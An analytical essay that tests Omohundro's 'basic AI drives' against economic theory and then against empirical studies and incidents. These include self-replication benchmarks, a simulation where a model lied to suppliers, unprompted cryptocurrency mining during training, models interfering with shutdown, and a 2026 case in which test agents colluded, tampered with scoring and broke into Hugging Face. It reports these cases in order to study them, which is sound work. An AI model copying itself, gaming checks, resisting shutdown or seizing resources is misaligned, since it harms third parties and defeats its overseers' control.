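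Suppose interceptions work 90% of the time, and a rocket has a 1% chance of doing $5 million of damage. Firing would prevent $45,000 of expected damage, which is less than an interceptor costs, so the system should let the rocket land. If the chance is 5%, firing would prevent $225,000, which is more than an interceptor costs, so the system should fire. Designers who get this wrong waste missiles or lose lives, so Omohundro expected them to build expected-utility maximisers for any important task.

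This seems right about the incentive, but the example also shows how a system can be rational without developing the drives. As Omohundro describes it, the controller chooses which rockets to shoot at, but it can't choose to buy more interceptors or copy itself to another battery.

### Can a system want something outside its search space?

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, turns this into a general objection. A chess program looks for good moves within a *search space*, the set of possibilities its designers defined. The post argues that the program's goal has no meaning outside that space, so extra computing power could never lead it to rob anyone. It also expresses doubt that AI systems have goals in the way people do, but accepts talk of goals as useful shorthand.

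The post argues that it begs the question to reply that designers could give a system a wider search space. For example, if someone taught chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, it would be unsurprising for the drone to kill its opponent.

That answer supports most of Omohundro's argument. The robot he described could act outside the board, and according to the post, such a system might do what he predicted. The remaining dispute is whether people will build systems with such wide options. Companies now sell agents based on language models that can write and run programs, use websites and spend money, so these agents can in principle do most of what a person can do from a keyboard.

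Naudé reached a similar conclusion to the Utrecht post, but for a different reason. Leonard Savage thought expected utility theory suited *small worlds*, where a person can always consider every possibility before acting. In a large world, some possibilities can't be dealt with until they arise. Naudé argued that building AI on expected utility theory confines it to small worlds, such as chatbots and search engines, and that concerns about alignment are therefore less urgent.

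Naudé was writing about the narrow systems of 2022 and 2023, and his conclusion doesn't follow for systems with wider powers. Developers can put an AI system into a large world whether or not expected utility theory works well there. The system may choose badly, but it could still do a lot of harm. He cites simulations in which agents learned how much to save while poor and then saved the wrong amount when rich. Likewise, a system's good behaviour with small sums is weak evidence of what it would do with large ones.

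### Systems as rational as they can afford to be

No real system can carry out the full calculation that economic rationality requires. Herbert Simon objected to economists' model of people for the same reason. He proposed replacing it with *bounded rationality*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes as rationality tailored to agents with limited knowledge and computing power.

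Omohundro acknowledged in his Self-Aware Systems slides, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011), that real systems are "irrational, but not arbitrarily irrational," because each was shaped for a purpose. Markets, for example, shape companies to make profits.

He called a system *rationally shaped* if it is the best one that a fully rational designer could choose from a limited set $C$ of designs. A design consists of a rule $T$, which updates the system's memory $x_t$ after each observation $S_t$, and a rule $A$, which picks an action from that memory. The designer solves

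$$\max_{(T,A)\in C}\ \sum_{s} P(s \mid T, A)\,U(s)$$

where $s$ is a possible history of everything the system observes, $P(s \mid T, A)$ is the probability the designer gives to that history if the system follows the two rules, and $U$ is the designer's utility function.

The best design depends on how much computing power the designer has. With almost none, the best design is a system that always does the same thing. With a little more, it is a system that responds by reflex to what it senses. As computing power increases further, the best design becomes a system that learns simple facts, such as which of two levers gives the larger reward, then one that plans using a model of the world, and eventually one that redesigns itself.

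Omohundro's claims about the drives of AI systems that are not fully rational varied in strength. In a 2011 talk at Monash University, Australia, Omohundro said that these systems show the drives of fully rational ones "in many regimes." In 2013, Omohundro wrote that sufficiently powerful systems of this kind show all the problematic drives, and that weaker ones will try to gain resources and improve themselves until they can act on their motivations.

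The definition allows a milder result because $U$ is the designer's. Suppose a designer can build either of two chess robots. One lets people unplug it and wins 900 games, while the other guards its plug and wins 1,000. A designer who cares only about wins will choose the second, but one who would give up more than 100 wins to keep a working off switch will choose the first. Insects evolved to dodge predators because getting caught does not help them reproduce. Engineers, however, value being able to stop their machines, so a rational engineer would build in the self-protective drive only by mistake or because the customer wanted it.

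Limited computing power can help systems cooperate. Omohundro cites Abraham Neyman's work on simple machines that play the prisoner's dilemma many times. Perfectly rational players who know which round is the last betray each other in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Machines with too little memory to count the rounds can't reason this way, and two of them can keep cooperating.

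### Services instead of agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks the economic model describes the wrong kind of system. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he says that AI systems perform tasks for someone "in bounded time with bounded resources." *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), his later report, argues that general intelligence could take the form of many AI services, including services that develop new ones. For example, a translation service could become far better than any human translator and still do nothing except translate.

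Each service might trivially satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, but a system made of rational parts need not maximise any utility function itself, as with the board that chose its headquarters by majority vote. It might do so if all the parts had the same goal. Drexler also uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, that includes goals limited in time and resources, for which seizing more resources would be pointless.

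Drexler doubted that competition would push people to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, whereas Omohundro thought that military and economic pressure favours autonomy. Both could be right about different decisions. For example, a company may want an agent to handle a supplier's emails all night but not to choose the company's line of business.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler thought that the world still looked like one of AI services. But a single general language model could provide many services, which made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and he now considered their development likely. In his view, such models lack goals of their own, but a prompt can make them take on the role of an agent that plans to conquer the world.

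He also expected something like the drives to appear in a system of services as a *tropism*, a tendency without an intention behind it, like a plant's growth towards light. If a service becomes more useful, more people use it and its operators give it more computers, so it gains resources and running copies although no part of it is trying to get them.

### Does intelligence need many values?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the complex-systems researcher Francis Heylighen (2026) makes the stronger objection that a highly intelligent agent couldn't work by maximising one utility function at all. He starts from the *frame problem*, which he describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might be relevant to a decision. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences, and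 the real world offers far more.

Evolution gave animals many separate mechanisms that direct their attention to what matters. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before it calculates anything. These mechanisms often conflict, which Heylighen thinks is useful because each keeps the others from going to extremes. On his account, language models absorb a similar mixture of values from human writing, and a model asked to increase paperclip production wouldn't suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

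But chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without examining $10^{88}$ sequences. They use shortcuts to find good moves, and those moves still serve the single goal of winning. There are too many possibilities for anybody to maximise utility perfectly, as Omohundro had already accepted. Heylighen similarly argues that an AI could never list every obstacle to its plans, from termites to meteorites, but the chess robot doesn't need a full list to notice that someone is about to unplug it.

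Heylighen's second argument is that AI systems didn't evolve to compete for resources. Their goals come from users, and he sees no reason for them to want power or survival. But Omohundro's robot also got its goal from people, and it resisted being unplugged without having any survival instinct. A goal from a user could in principle have the same effect.

The claim about mixed values is more convincing. An agent that cares about many things is less likely to sacrifice all of them for paperclips, much as Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for money he could use. But this depends on which values the system has and how reliably it acts on them. Heylighen himself mentions that a model trying to save a user's job might look for information it could use to blackmail the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent such obvious offences with safeguards. If safeguards are necessary, human writing alone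 doesn't make every harmful step too implausible for a model to take.

### Goals written in ordinary language

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in a 2023 paper that *language agents* are safer than agents trained to maximise a reward. A language agent is a program that stores its goals, memories and plans as ordinary text and uses a language model to decide what to do next.

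Developers who train a paperclip maker by reinforcement learning must turn what they want into a numerical reward and hope that the system learns the intended goal from it. With a language agent, they can instead write a sentence telling it to make paperclips without hurting anyone. The language model can already interpret that instruction well, and people can read the agent's plans to see what it intends. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore expected language agents to have fewer badly specified rewards and fewer goals that generalise wrongly, and to be easier to understand.

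The argument is strongest if the text controls what the agent does. But the language model that reads the text has its own learned tendencies, and its written reasoning may omit what influenced its choice. Developers also increasingly train agents by rewarding them for completing long tasks. This brings back some of the problems that written goals were meant to avoid, because an agent may earn the reward for writing a program that passes its tests, even if the program doesn't do what the user wanted.

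### An employee the employer can't watch

Even an AI that works for people might not do exactly what they want. Economists study this as the *principal–agent problem*, in which one party, the principal, hires another, the agent, who knows more about the work and has different interests.

Suppose a task succeeds 90% of the time if the agent works hard and 60% of the time if it doesn't, and the agent dislikes hard work as much as losing 3 units of pay. The principal sees only whether the task succeeded. To make hard work worthwhile, the principal must offer a bonus $b$ for success such that $0.9b - 3 \ge 0.6b$, so the bonus must be at least 10. With a bonus of 10, the agent's expected pay is 9, which is 6 more than it needs to make up for the effort. Economists call this surplus an *agency rent*. If the task succeeded 80% of the time without hard work, success would be weaker evidence of effort,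 and the rent would rise to 24.

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson questioned fears that AI systems would slip out of control as they became more capable. He pointed out that economists' principal-agent models give no general reason to expect disaster when agents are cleverer than the people who hire them. In these models the agents earn rents, and a principal who finds the rent too high can refuse to hire them.

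Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in 2020 that these models reveal little about the cases people fear. The models usually assume that the principal knows what the agent could do and that courts will enforce the contract. A very capable AI might find options its principal never thought of, or be able to ignore the contract. Carlier and Davidson still thought the models could help with less extreme cases, in which AI systems take a growing share of what they produce.

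Naudé, following the economist Wagner, adds a third party, the company that provides the AI assistant. The user depends on both the assistant and the company. If a shopping assistant recommends a more expensive printer because its provider earns a commission on the sale, the assistant may be doing exactly what the provider wants and have no interests of its own. Some conflicts between users and AI systems are therefore conflicts between users and companies.

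### Are language models consistent?

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chatbot model, fit the economic model. They gave it a series of budgets to divide between two goods at different prices, in tasks covering risky investments, payments at different times, sharing with another person, and food.

The study tested whether the choices all fit one set of preferences. Suppose a shopper buys four apples when two apples and two pears would have cost less, and on another day buys two apples and two pears when four apples would have cost less. The two choices suggest opposite preferences, so no utility function that values more fruit fits both. The study scored consistency from 0 to 1, where 0.95 means roughly that the choices are consistent if we ignore cost differences of up to 5% of the budget.

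In all four areas, the model's choices were more consistent than those of people who did the same tasks. But they became much less consistent when the researchers described the prices differently or asked it to choose from a list. Such changes wouldn't affect an economically rational agent. Following a simple rule is also an easy way to get a high score. A shopper who always spends half the budget on each of two goods is perfectly consistent, even without weighing one against the other.

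In 2024, Narun Raman and colleagues broke economic rationality into dozens of separate skills and tested fourteen language models on them. The tests measure capability rather than behavior, since a model can answer a question about expected utility correctly without applying the theory when it acts.

The most discussed evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They asked many models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives. Because models don't always give the same answer, the researchers assigned each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and looked for values that best predicted how often a model would choose $x$ over $y$:

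$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ converts the scaled difference into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.125, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

The fit was better for more capable models, which rarely had circular preferences like the traveller's. The larger models also valued gambles roughly at the average utility of their outcomes. Omohundro would have expected this from more capable systems, although these models hadn't repaired their own preferences. Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to value people's lives more in some countries than in others, and its own wellbeing more than that of a middle-class American.

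Critics have questioned whether such answers reveal stable values. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that minor changes in how a question is presented can greatly alter the values models seem to have. They also showed that forcing a model to choose can create an apparent preference between groups of people that largely disappears when a neutral answer is allowed. Forced choices are a particular problem for testing economic rationality, because they hide preferential gaps. Someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album will still name one if forced to choose, and the researcher will record a preference.

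Even if a model's preferences are consistent, it could prefer fewer computers to more, or rank every outcome by how well it respects other people's property. A system with inconsistent preferences might still take every computer it could reach. In a separate test of what models prefer, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to favour outcomes that gave them influence without coercion but to dislike those that gave them coercive power. The models were answering questions about imagined outcomes, so we can't infer from their answers what they would do with a real opportunity.

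### What happens when models run a business

Trials in which a model runs a business come closer to testing how it acts. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, introduced one such trial, Vending-Bench, in early 2025. A model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its results varied widely. In one run it wrongly decided that the business had closed, and then tried to report the continuing $2 charges to the FBI as a crime.

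Later models did better. Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, covers a full year and includes suppliers who try to cheat. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500 on average, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so these models were still far from maximising profit.

Opus 4.6 also promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. This is good evidence that the model could pursue money single-mindedly when instructed to, but weak evidence that it would pursue money without such instructions.

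In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. It was supposed to make a profit but lost money. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes at a loss and let customers talk it into discounts.

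In December 2025, Anthropic reported a second phase that used newer models and better tools and had far fewer losses. The company also added a second AI as a manager to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. The manager reduced the number of discounts, but it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

The shop might suggest that Claude models care more about pleasing customers than about money, but the later simulation might suggest the opposite. The trials aren't a clean comparison, because they used different generations of models and simulated customers can't complain to colleagues as real ones can. Still, the contrast suggests that a model's instructions and surroundings can matter as much as any stable preference for money. To predict whether such a system would acquire resources, we would need to know its assigned role as well as what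 it had learned to value.

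## Have AI systems acquired resources or copied themselves without being told to?

Claude Opus 4.6's ruthless pursuit of money in the vending simulation shows a *capability*, what a system can do when told to. Omohundro's prediction is about *propensity*, what a system tends to do unprompted. A system needs both for the prediction to come true, since one that can't copy itself won't do so whatever its goal. But a system could pass every test of copying and still never copy itself unless asked.

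### Copying on request

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software tools and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The following year the group reported that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves. These models had access to their own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the task mainly tested whether they could copy files, start a program and fix any problems. The leading commercial models run on their developers' servers, so they would first have to get their weights off those servers.

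RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides self-copying into parts. An agent has to obtain money and computers, get hold of the model's weights, start a copy on a new machine and keep it running. The best-performing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. It could rent computers but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up a copy that would last. AISI concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of copying itself.

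AISI later reported that success on component skills of this kind had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that models would still be unlikely to succeed under real conditions, which are harder than the tests. An agent also has to complete every step. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, though it might be able to retry failed steps.

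### When the job seems to call for copies

To study whether models tend to copy themselves without being told to, researchers have to leave copying out of the instructions. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* with 21 models, counting a model twice if they ran it both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They ran each model ten times in each of two situations, as an agent handling outside requests on a computer cluster.

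In one situation the number of requests rose sharply. The instructions told the agent to keep its workload within healthy limits and to take "appropriate measures" if it didn't. It could do so by starting more copies of its own service with a standard administrator's command. In the other, an automatic process was gradually removing running copies to free up resources, and the instructions told the agent to keep its service available. The researchers recorded how often each model made more copies than the job required:

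| Model | Too many copies under heavy load | Too many copies under threat of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10 of 10 trials | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 21 agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Fourteen made too many copies at least once under heavy load, and eleven did so under threat of removal. They also argue that threats to survival can trigger aggressive copying. The results for the Claude models fit that claim, but across all 21 agents, the rate of excessive copying was higher under threat than under heavy load for seven, lower for ten, and zero in both conditions for four.

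Most of the copying happened because the agents were following instructions. Zhang and colleagues call it a legitimate solution to the heavy load, and a human administrator would do the same. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier report from the same Shanghai laboratory, describes a similar test and attributes the risk to the agent's own decision to copy itself. But if copying is the usual way to do the job an agent was given, an agent that copies itself may only have decided to do that job.

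The surplus copies are harder to explain by obedience. They could be a case of the endless search for certainty that Bostrom described, since the agent gives up nothing by making them. But a careless agent would also make too many, and some of the results suggest carelessness. Under heavy load, Qwen3-8B made too many copies in seven trials without step-by-step reasoning and five with it. The larger Qwen3-32B did so in ten trials without reasoning and eight with it. In one trial with reasoning, the smaller model started a second copy, saw that the load hadn't fallen and checked whether the copy was working before adding more. If careful calculation were producing the surplus, more reasoning should not have reduced it. But the differences are small, and two of the paper's tables give the Qwen3-32B figures for the threat of removal the opposite way round.

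The researchers then added a sentence to the heavy-load instructions that forbade the agent from using or interfering with the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, o4-mini went from copying itself in nine trials to two, and Qwen3-32B without reasoning went from ten to nine. The researchers write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their results show Claude Sonnet 4 still copying itself in all ten trials. The added sentence made the instructions hard to follow, because the agent still had to reduce its load and any copy would use the cluster's resources.

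Another version of the instructions kept the ban and added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. o4-mini copied itself in three of ten trials, up from two. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made no copies.

Some copies would also be more useful than others to an agent that wanted to survive. An open model's copy included its weights, while a commercial model's copy was only the agent program, which kept calling the same model on the developer's servers. Such a copy could protect the service from a process that was removing copies from the cluster, but not from the developer.

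### Agents that can run out of energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models in a simulated world where agents look for food on a grid. Every step uses energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can move, stay put, share energy, attack another agent and take its energy, or spend 150 units of energy on reproducing. The prompt describes the world and lists these actions, but it doesn't tell the agents to survive or give them any other goal.

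When food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their numbers grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami used only this model for that experiment because unlimited growth made the simulation too expensive. They also switched off sharing and attacking, so an agent with spare energy could do little except move or reproduce. In a later experiment with a population limit, agents running GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while those running GPT-4o kept exploring.

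In trials where two agents had 20 units of energy each and no food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent 83% of the time, and each of the two Gemini models did so 50% of the time. The other five models, including both Claude models, never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. One agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when the prompt called the situation a game. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five trials with the ordinary prompt and one with the game prompt. If the wording made no difference, six attacks in twelve trials would still split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

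If the effect is real, role-play explains it better than a stable desire for energy does. A language model trained on human writing may choose "attack" because starving creatures in stories often do. Calling the story a game could suggest a different continuation even though the agent has just as much to gain by attacking. An economically rational agent would ignore the label unless it changed what the agent believed or wanted.

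The lack of an assigned goal also makes this a poor test of Omohundro's argument. The chess robot protects itself because it can't win games if it is switched off, and an agent with no goal has no such reason to protect itself. If a model with no assigned goal tries to stay alive, either it acquired a goal or a preference for survival in training, or it is doing what the prompt suggests its character should do.

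In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami did give the agents a goal, which was to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, but they got only about half as far on the poisoned path as on the safe one, presumably because the poison killed them. If no agent could reach the treasure alive, turning back didn't reduce GPT-4o's chance of fetching it, so its refusals don't show that it valued survival more than the task.

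Yufei He and colleagues asked in 2025 whether training makes such behaviour more likely. They used their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, to compare models trained mainly by reinforcement learning to reach goals with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. They expected the goal-trained models to adopt more unrequested intermediate goals, and reported cases of a model asked to make money that turned to copying itself. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, since the request to make money didn't mention copying. But models trained differently usually also differ in ability and age, so the comparison alone can't show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

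### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

An AI system could also start acquiring resources during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent that a team at Alibaba trained by reinforcement learning. ROME practised computing tasks inside *sandboxes*, which are environments meant to be closed off from other systems. The developers reported that a firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. They first took it for an ordinary security breach, then found that the traffic coincided with the agent's training sessions. They said that no prompt had asked for mining and described it as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

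The incident would support Omohundro's economic explanation only if ROME had a longer-term goal or some plan for spending the coins. An agent gains from money only if it can spend it on something that serves its goal. If ROME's goal was to complete the current task, coins that arrived after the session ended were useless to it, and mining took up processors it could have used for the task.

The agent might instead have been repeating something from its training data. People who gain control of other people's servers often use them to mine cryptocurrency, and there are many descriptions of how they do it. An agent that tries commands more or less at random might start on the commands from one of these descriptions and continue with the rest. Training could also have reinforced the behavior if mining happened to occur in sessions that earned a high reward.

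The agent's full record of actions and reasoning could help decide between these explanations. A plan to buy more computing power would suggest means-end reasoning, especially if the agent controlled the account meant to receive the coins. If the agent never referred to the coins again, imitation would be more likely. The developers could also check whether the agent earned more reward in sessions with mining than in similar sessions without it.

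### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents to read these records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators warn that they may have missed some of the model's errors.

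OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a test program using one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof of success. The instructions ruled out other methods. But in an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the specified flaw couldn't be used to get the flag, so many agents had impossible tasks without knowing it.

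OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained the flags, so they began a series of joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

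The agents obtained login credentials for Hugging Face, use of a computer that a customer had rented from a cloud company, and administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached systems belonging to other companies. AISI had cautioned that success in its tests might not carry over to real conditions, but these agents did obtain resources from real companies. But METR's account doesn't describe them copying themselves, and OpenAI had launched the many instances that worked together.

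### Why did the agents join in?

METR's investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. Most agents gave several reasons: 97 wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 wanted infrastructure or credentials more broadly, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail.

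This is the clearest case so far of AI agents seeking resources as a means to something else. Nobody asked the agents to find credentials. They looked for them because they thought credentials would help them pass. One coordinating agent had hoped Hugging Face's computers might be connected to its test program. It seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

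The agents' goal was also modest, since passing the test would fully satisfy it. But an agent with an impossible task is in the same position as the chess robot that needed 1,500 wins. If it cares only about passing, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by breaking into another company is better than none. Omohundro's argument therefore fits the agents with impossible tasks better than those that could have passed honestly.

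The agents' behavior fits a drive for self-preservation less well. Many agents took part in experiments that could end their runs or ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated when others urged it to end its run for an experiment, then reasoned "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An economically rational agent would reason this way if it gave some weight to the others' success and thought it had little left to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to agree.

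The agents behaved more like allies than like self-interested copies. One agent that was running out of time passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget. Many shared their discoveries without getting anything in return, and METR saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances, and one researcher suggested to the investigators that this training could explain the behavior.

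Most agents gave little weight to Hugging Face's interests. METR read the agents' reasoning and found that many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. This contradicts an earlier report in Fortune (July 2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. One agent wrote that the attack was out of scope, but added "task impossible, peers doing it" and continued. A few held back, including one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hijacked computer. METR found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

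### Were they reasoning, or repeating what training had rewarded?

The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, so obeying their instructions can't explain the attack. Some may have been obeying other agents. A quarter of the 100 agents in METR's sample joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work, and some treated the group's decisions as binding.

Faults in the test contributed a great deal to the incident. The impossible tasks made agents look for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had left a channel through which they could find each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the safeguards on its products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. These faults explain the agents' motive and opportunity, but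 not why so many used the opportunity after recognising that it was out of bounds.

Role-play may have influenced how the agents described themselves. They took names, were very excited to discover other agents and spoke of a "collective" that asked for sacrifices, as characters in science fiction might. But they also worked for days on practical problems, tested their ideas and abandoned some that failed. An agent can pursue a goal while playing a part, and the harm to Hugging Face was the same whether or not the agents were role-playing.

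The strongest alternative to Omohundro's explanation is that agents pick up these habits in training. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour had appeared in its research environment more than two months before the break-in. OpenAI has also said that agents used unauthorised message boards during training from May. An agent that often earned rewards by finding out how a scoring system worked would learn to look for this information, even when it didn't need it.

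The agents' uneven attempts to hide their cheating support this. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions, but they openly discussed cheating in their reasoning, seemingly unconcerned that a scoring system might read it. The investigators weren't sure why. They suggest that OpenAI's practice of not training models on their reasoning may have taught the agents that scoring systems ignore it, though the agents could also have got the idea from reading about the test. An agent working out from first principles how to deceive a scoring system would presumably have considered both its reasoning and the record of its actions.

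Habit and means-end reasoning are also compatible. Training that rewards an agent for completing long, difficult tasks will tend to reward skill at finding useful means, including resources. In his later papers, Omohundro expected designers to shape systems into approximately rational agents in this way. The disagreement is about how general the resulting behavior is. Agents that learned only to defeat scoring systems might behave well when nobody was scoring them, while agents that learned to get whatever helps with a goal would look for resources in many other situations too.

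### What would tell the explanations apart

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one feature of a situation and leaving the rest alone:

| If the cause is | then taking resources or making copies should |
|---|---|
| means-end reasoning | stop when it no longer helps with the goal, and take new forms when the old ones stop working |
| a habit from training | resemble what training rewarded, and continue for a while even where it is useless |
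| role-play | change with the wording of the story, even if the agent has as much to gain as before |
| obedience to the prompt | stop when the user makes clear that it is unwanted |
| a misconfigured test | stop when someone repairs the fault |

The economic argument predicts the behaviour in the first row, and predicts that it will appear in systems with very different goals and become more effective as systems become more capable. An agent may still use a bad method because it wrongly believes the method will work, as the agents at OpenAI did when they tried to defeat a check that didn't exist. The important question is whether the agent would stop once it learned the truth. OpenAI could have told some of the agents that no such check existed and watched whether they submitted their flags or continued the attack.

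In the simulated world, researchers could give an agent treasure to collect and vary whether its offspring can carry it. If the agent reproduces only when they can, it is treating reproduction as a means of collecting treasure. If it reproduces just as often when they can't, and loses treasure as a result, habit or role-play is a more likely explanation.

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with their shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. How often they did so depended on how clearly the instructions told them to allow shutdown and how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. Omohundro predicted such interference, but the effect of clear instructions suggests that the models partly misunderstood what the user wanted, or gave the user's wishes some weight against finishing the task.

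To explain the Hugging Face attack, an outside investigator would need access to the model and its training history. METR's investigators couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, and the scope they had agreed excluded how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has called for deeper investigations that examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs rewarded such conduct. If OpenAI found that they had, it could train a similar model without those rewards and give it the same impossible tasks. If the new model reported that the tasks were impossible, that would point to a habit learned in training as the main cause of the attack. If it still looked for credentials, that would be much stronger evidence for Omohundro's argument.
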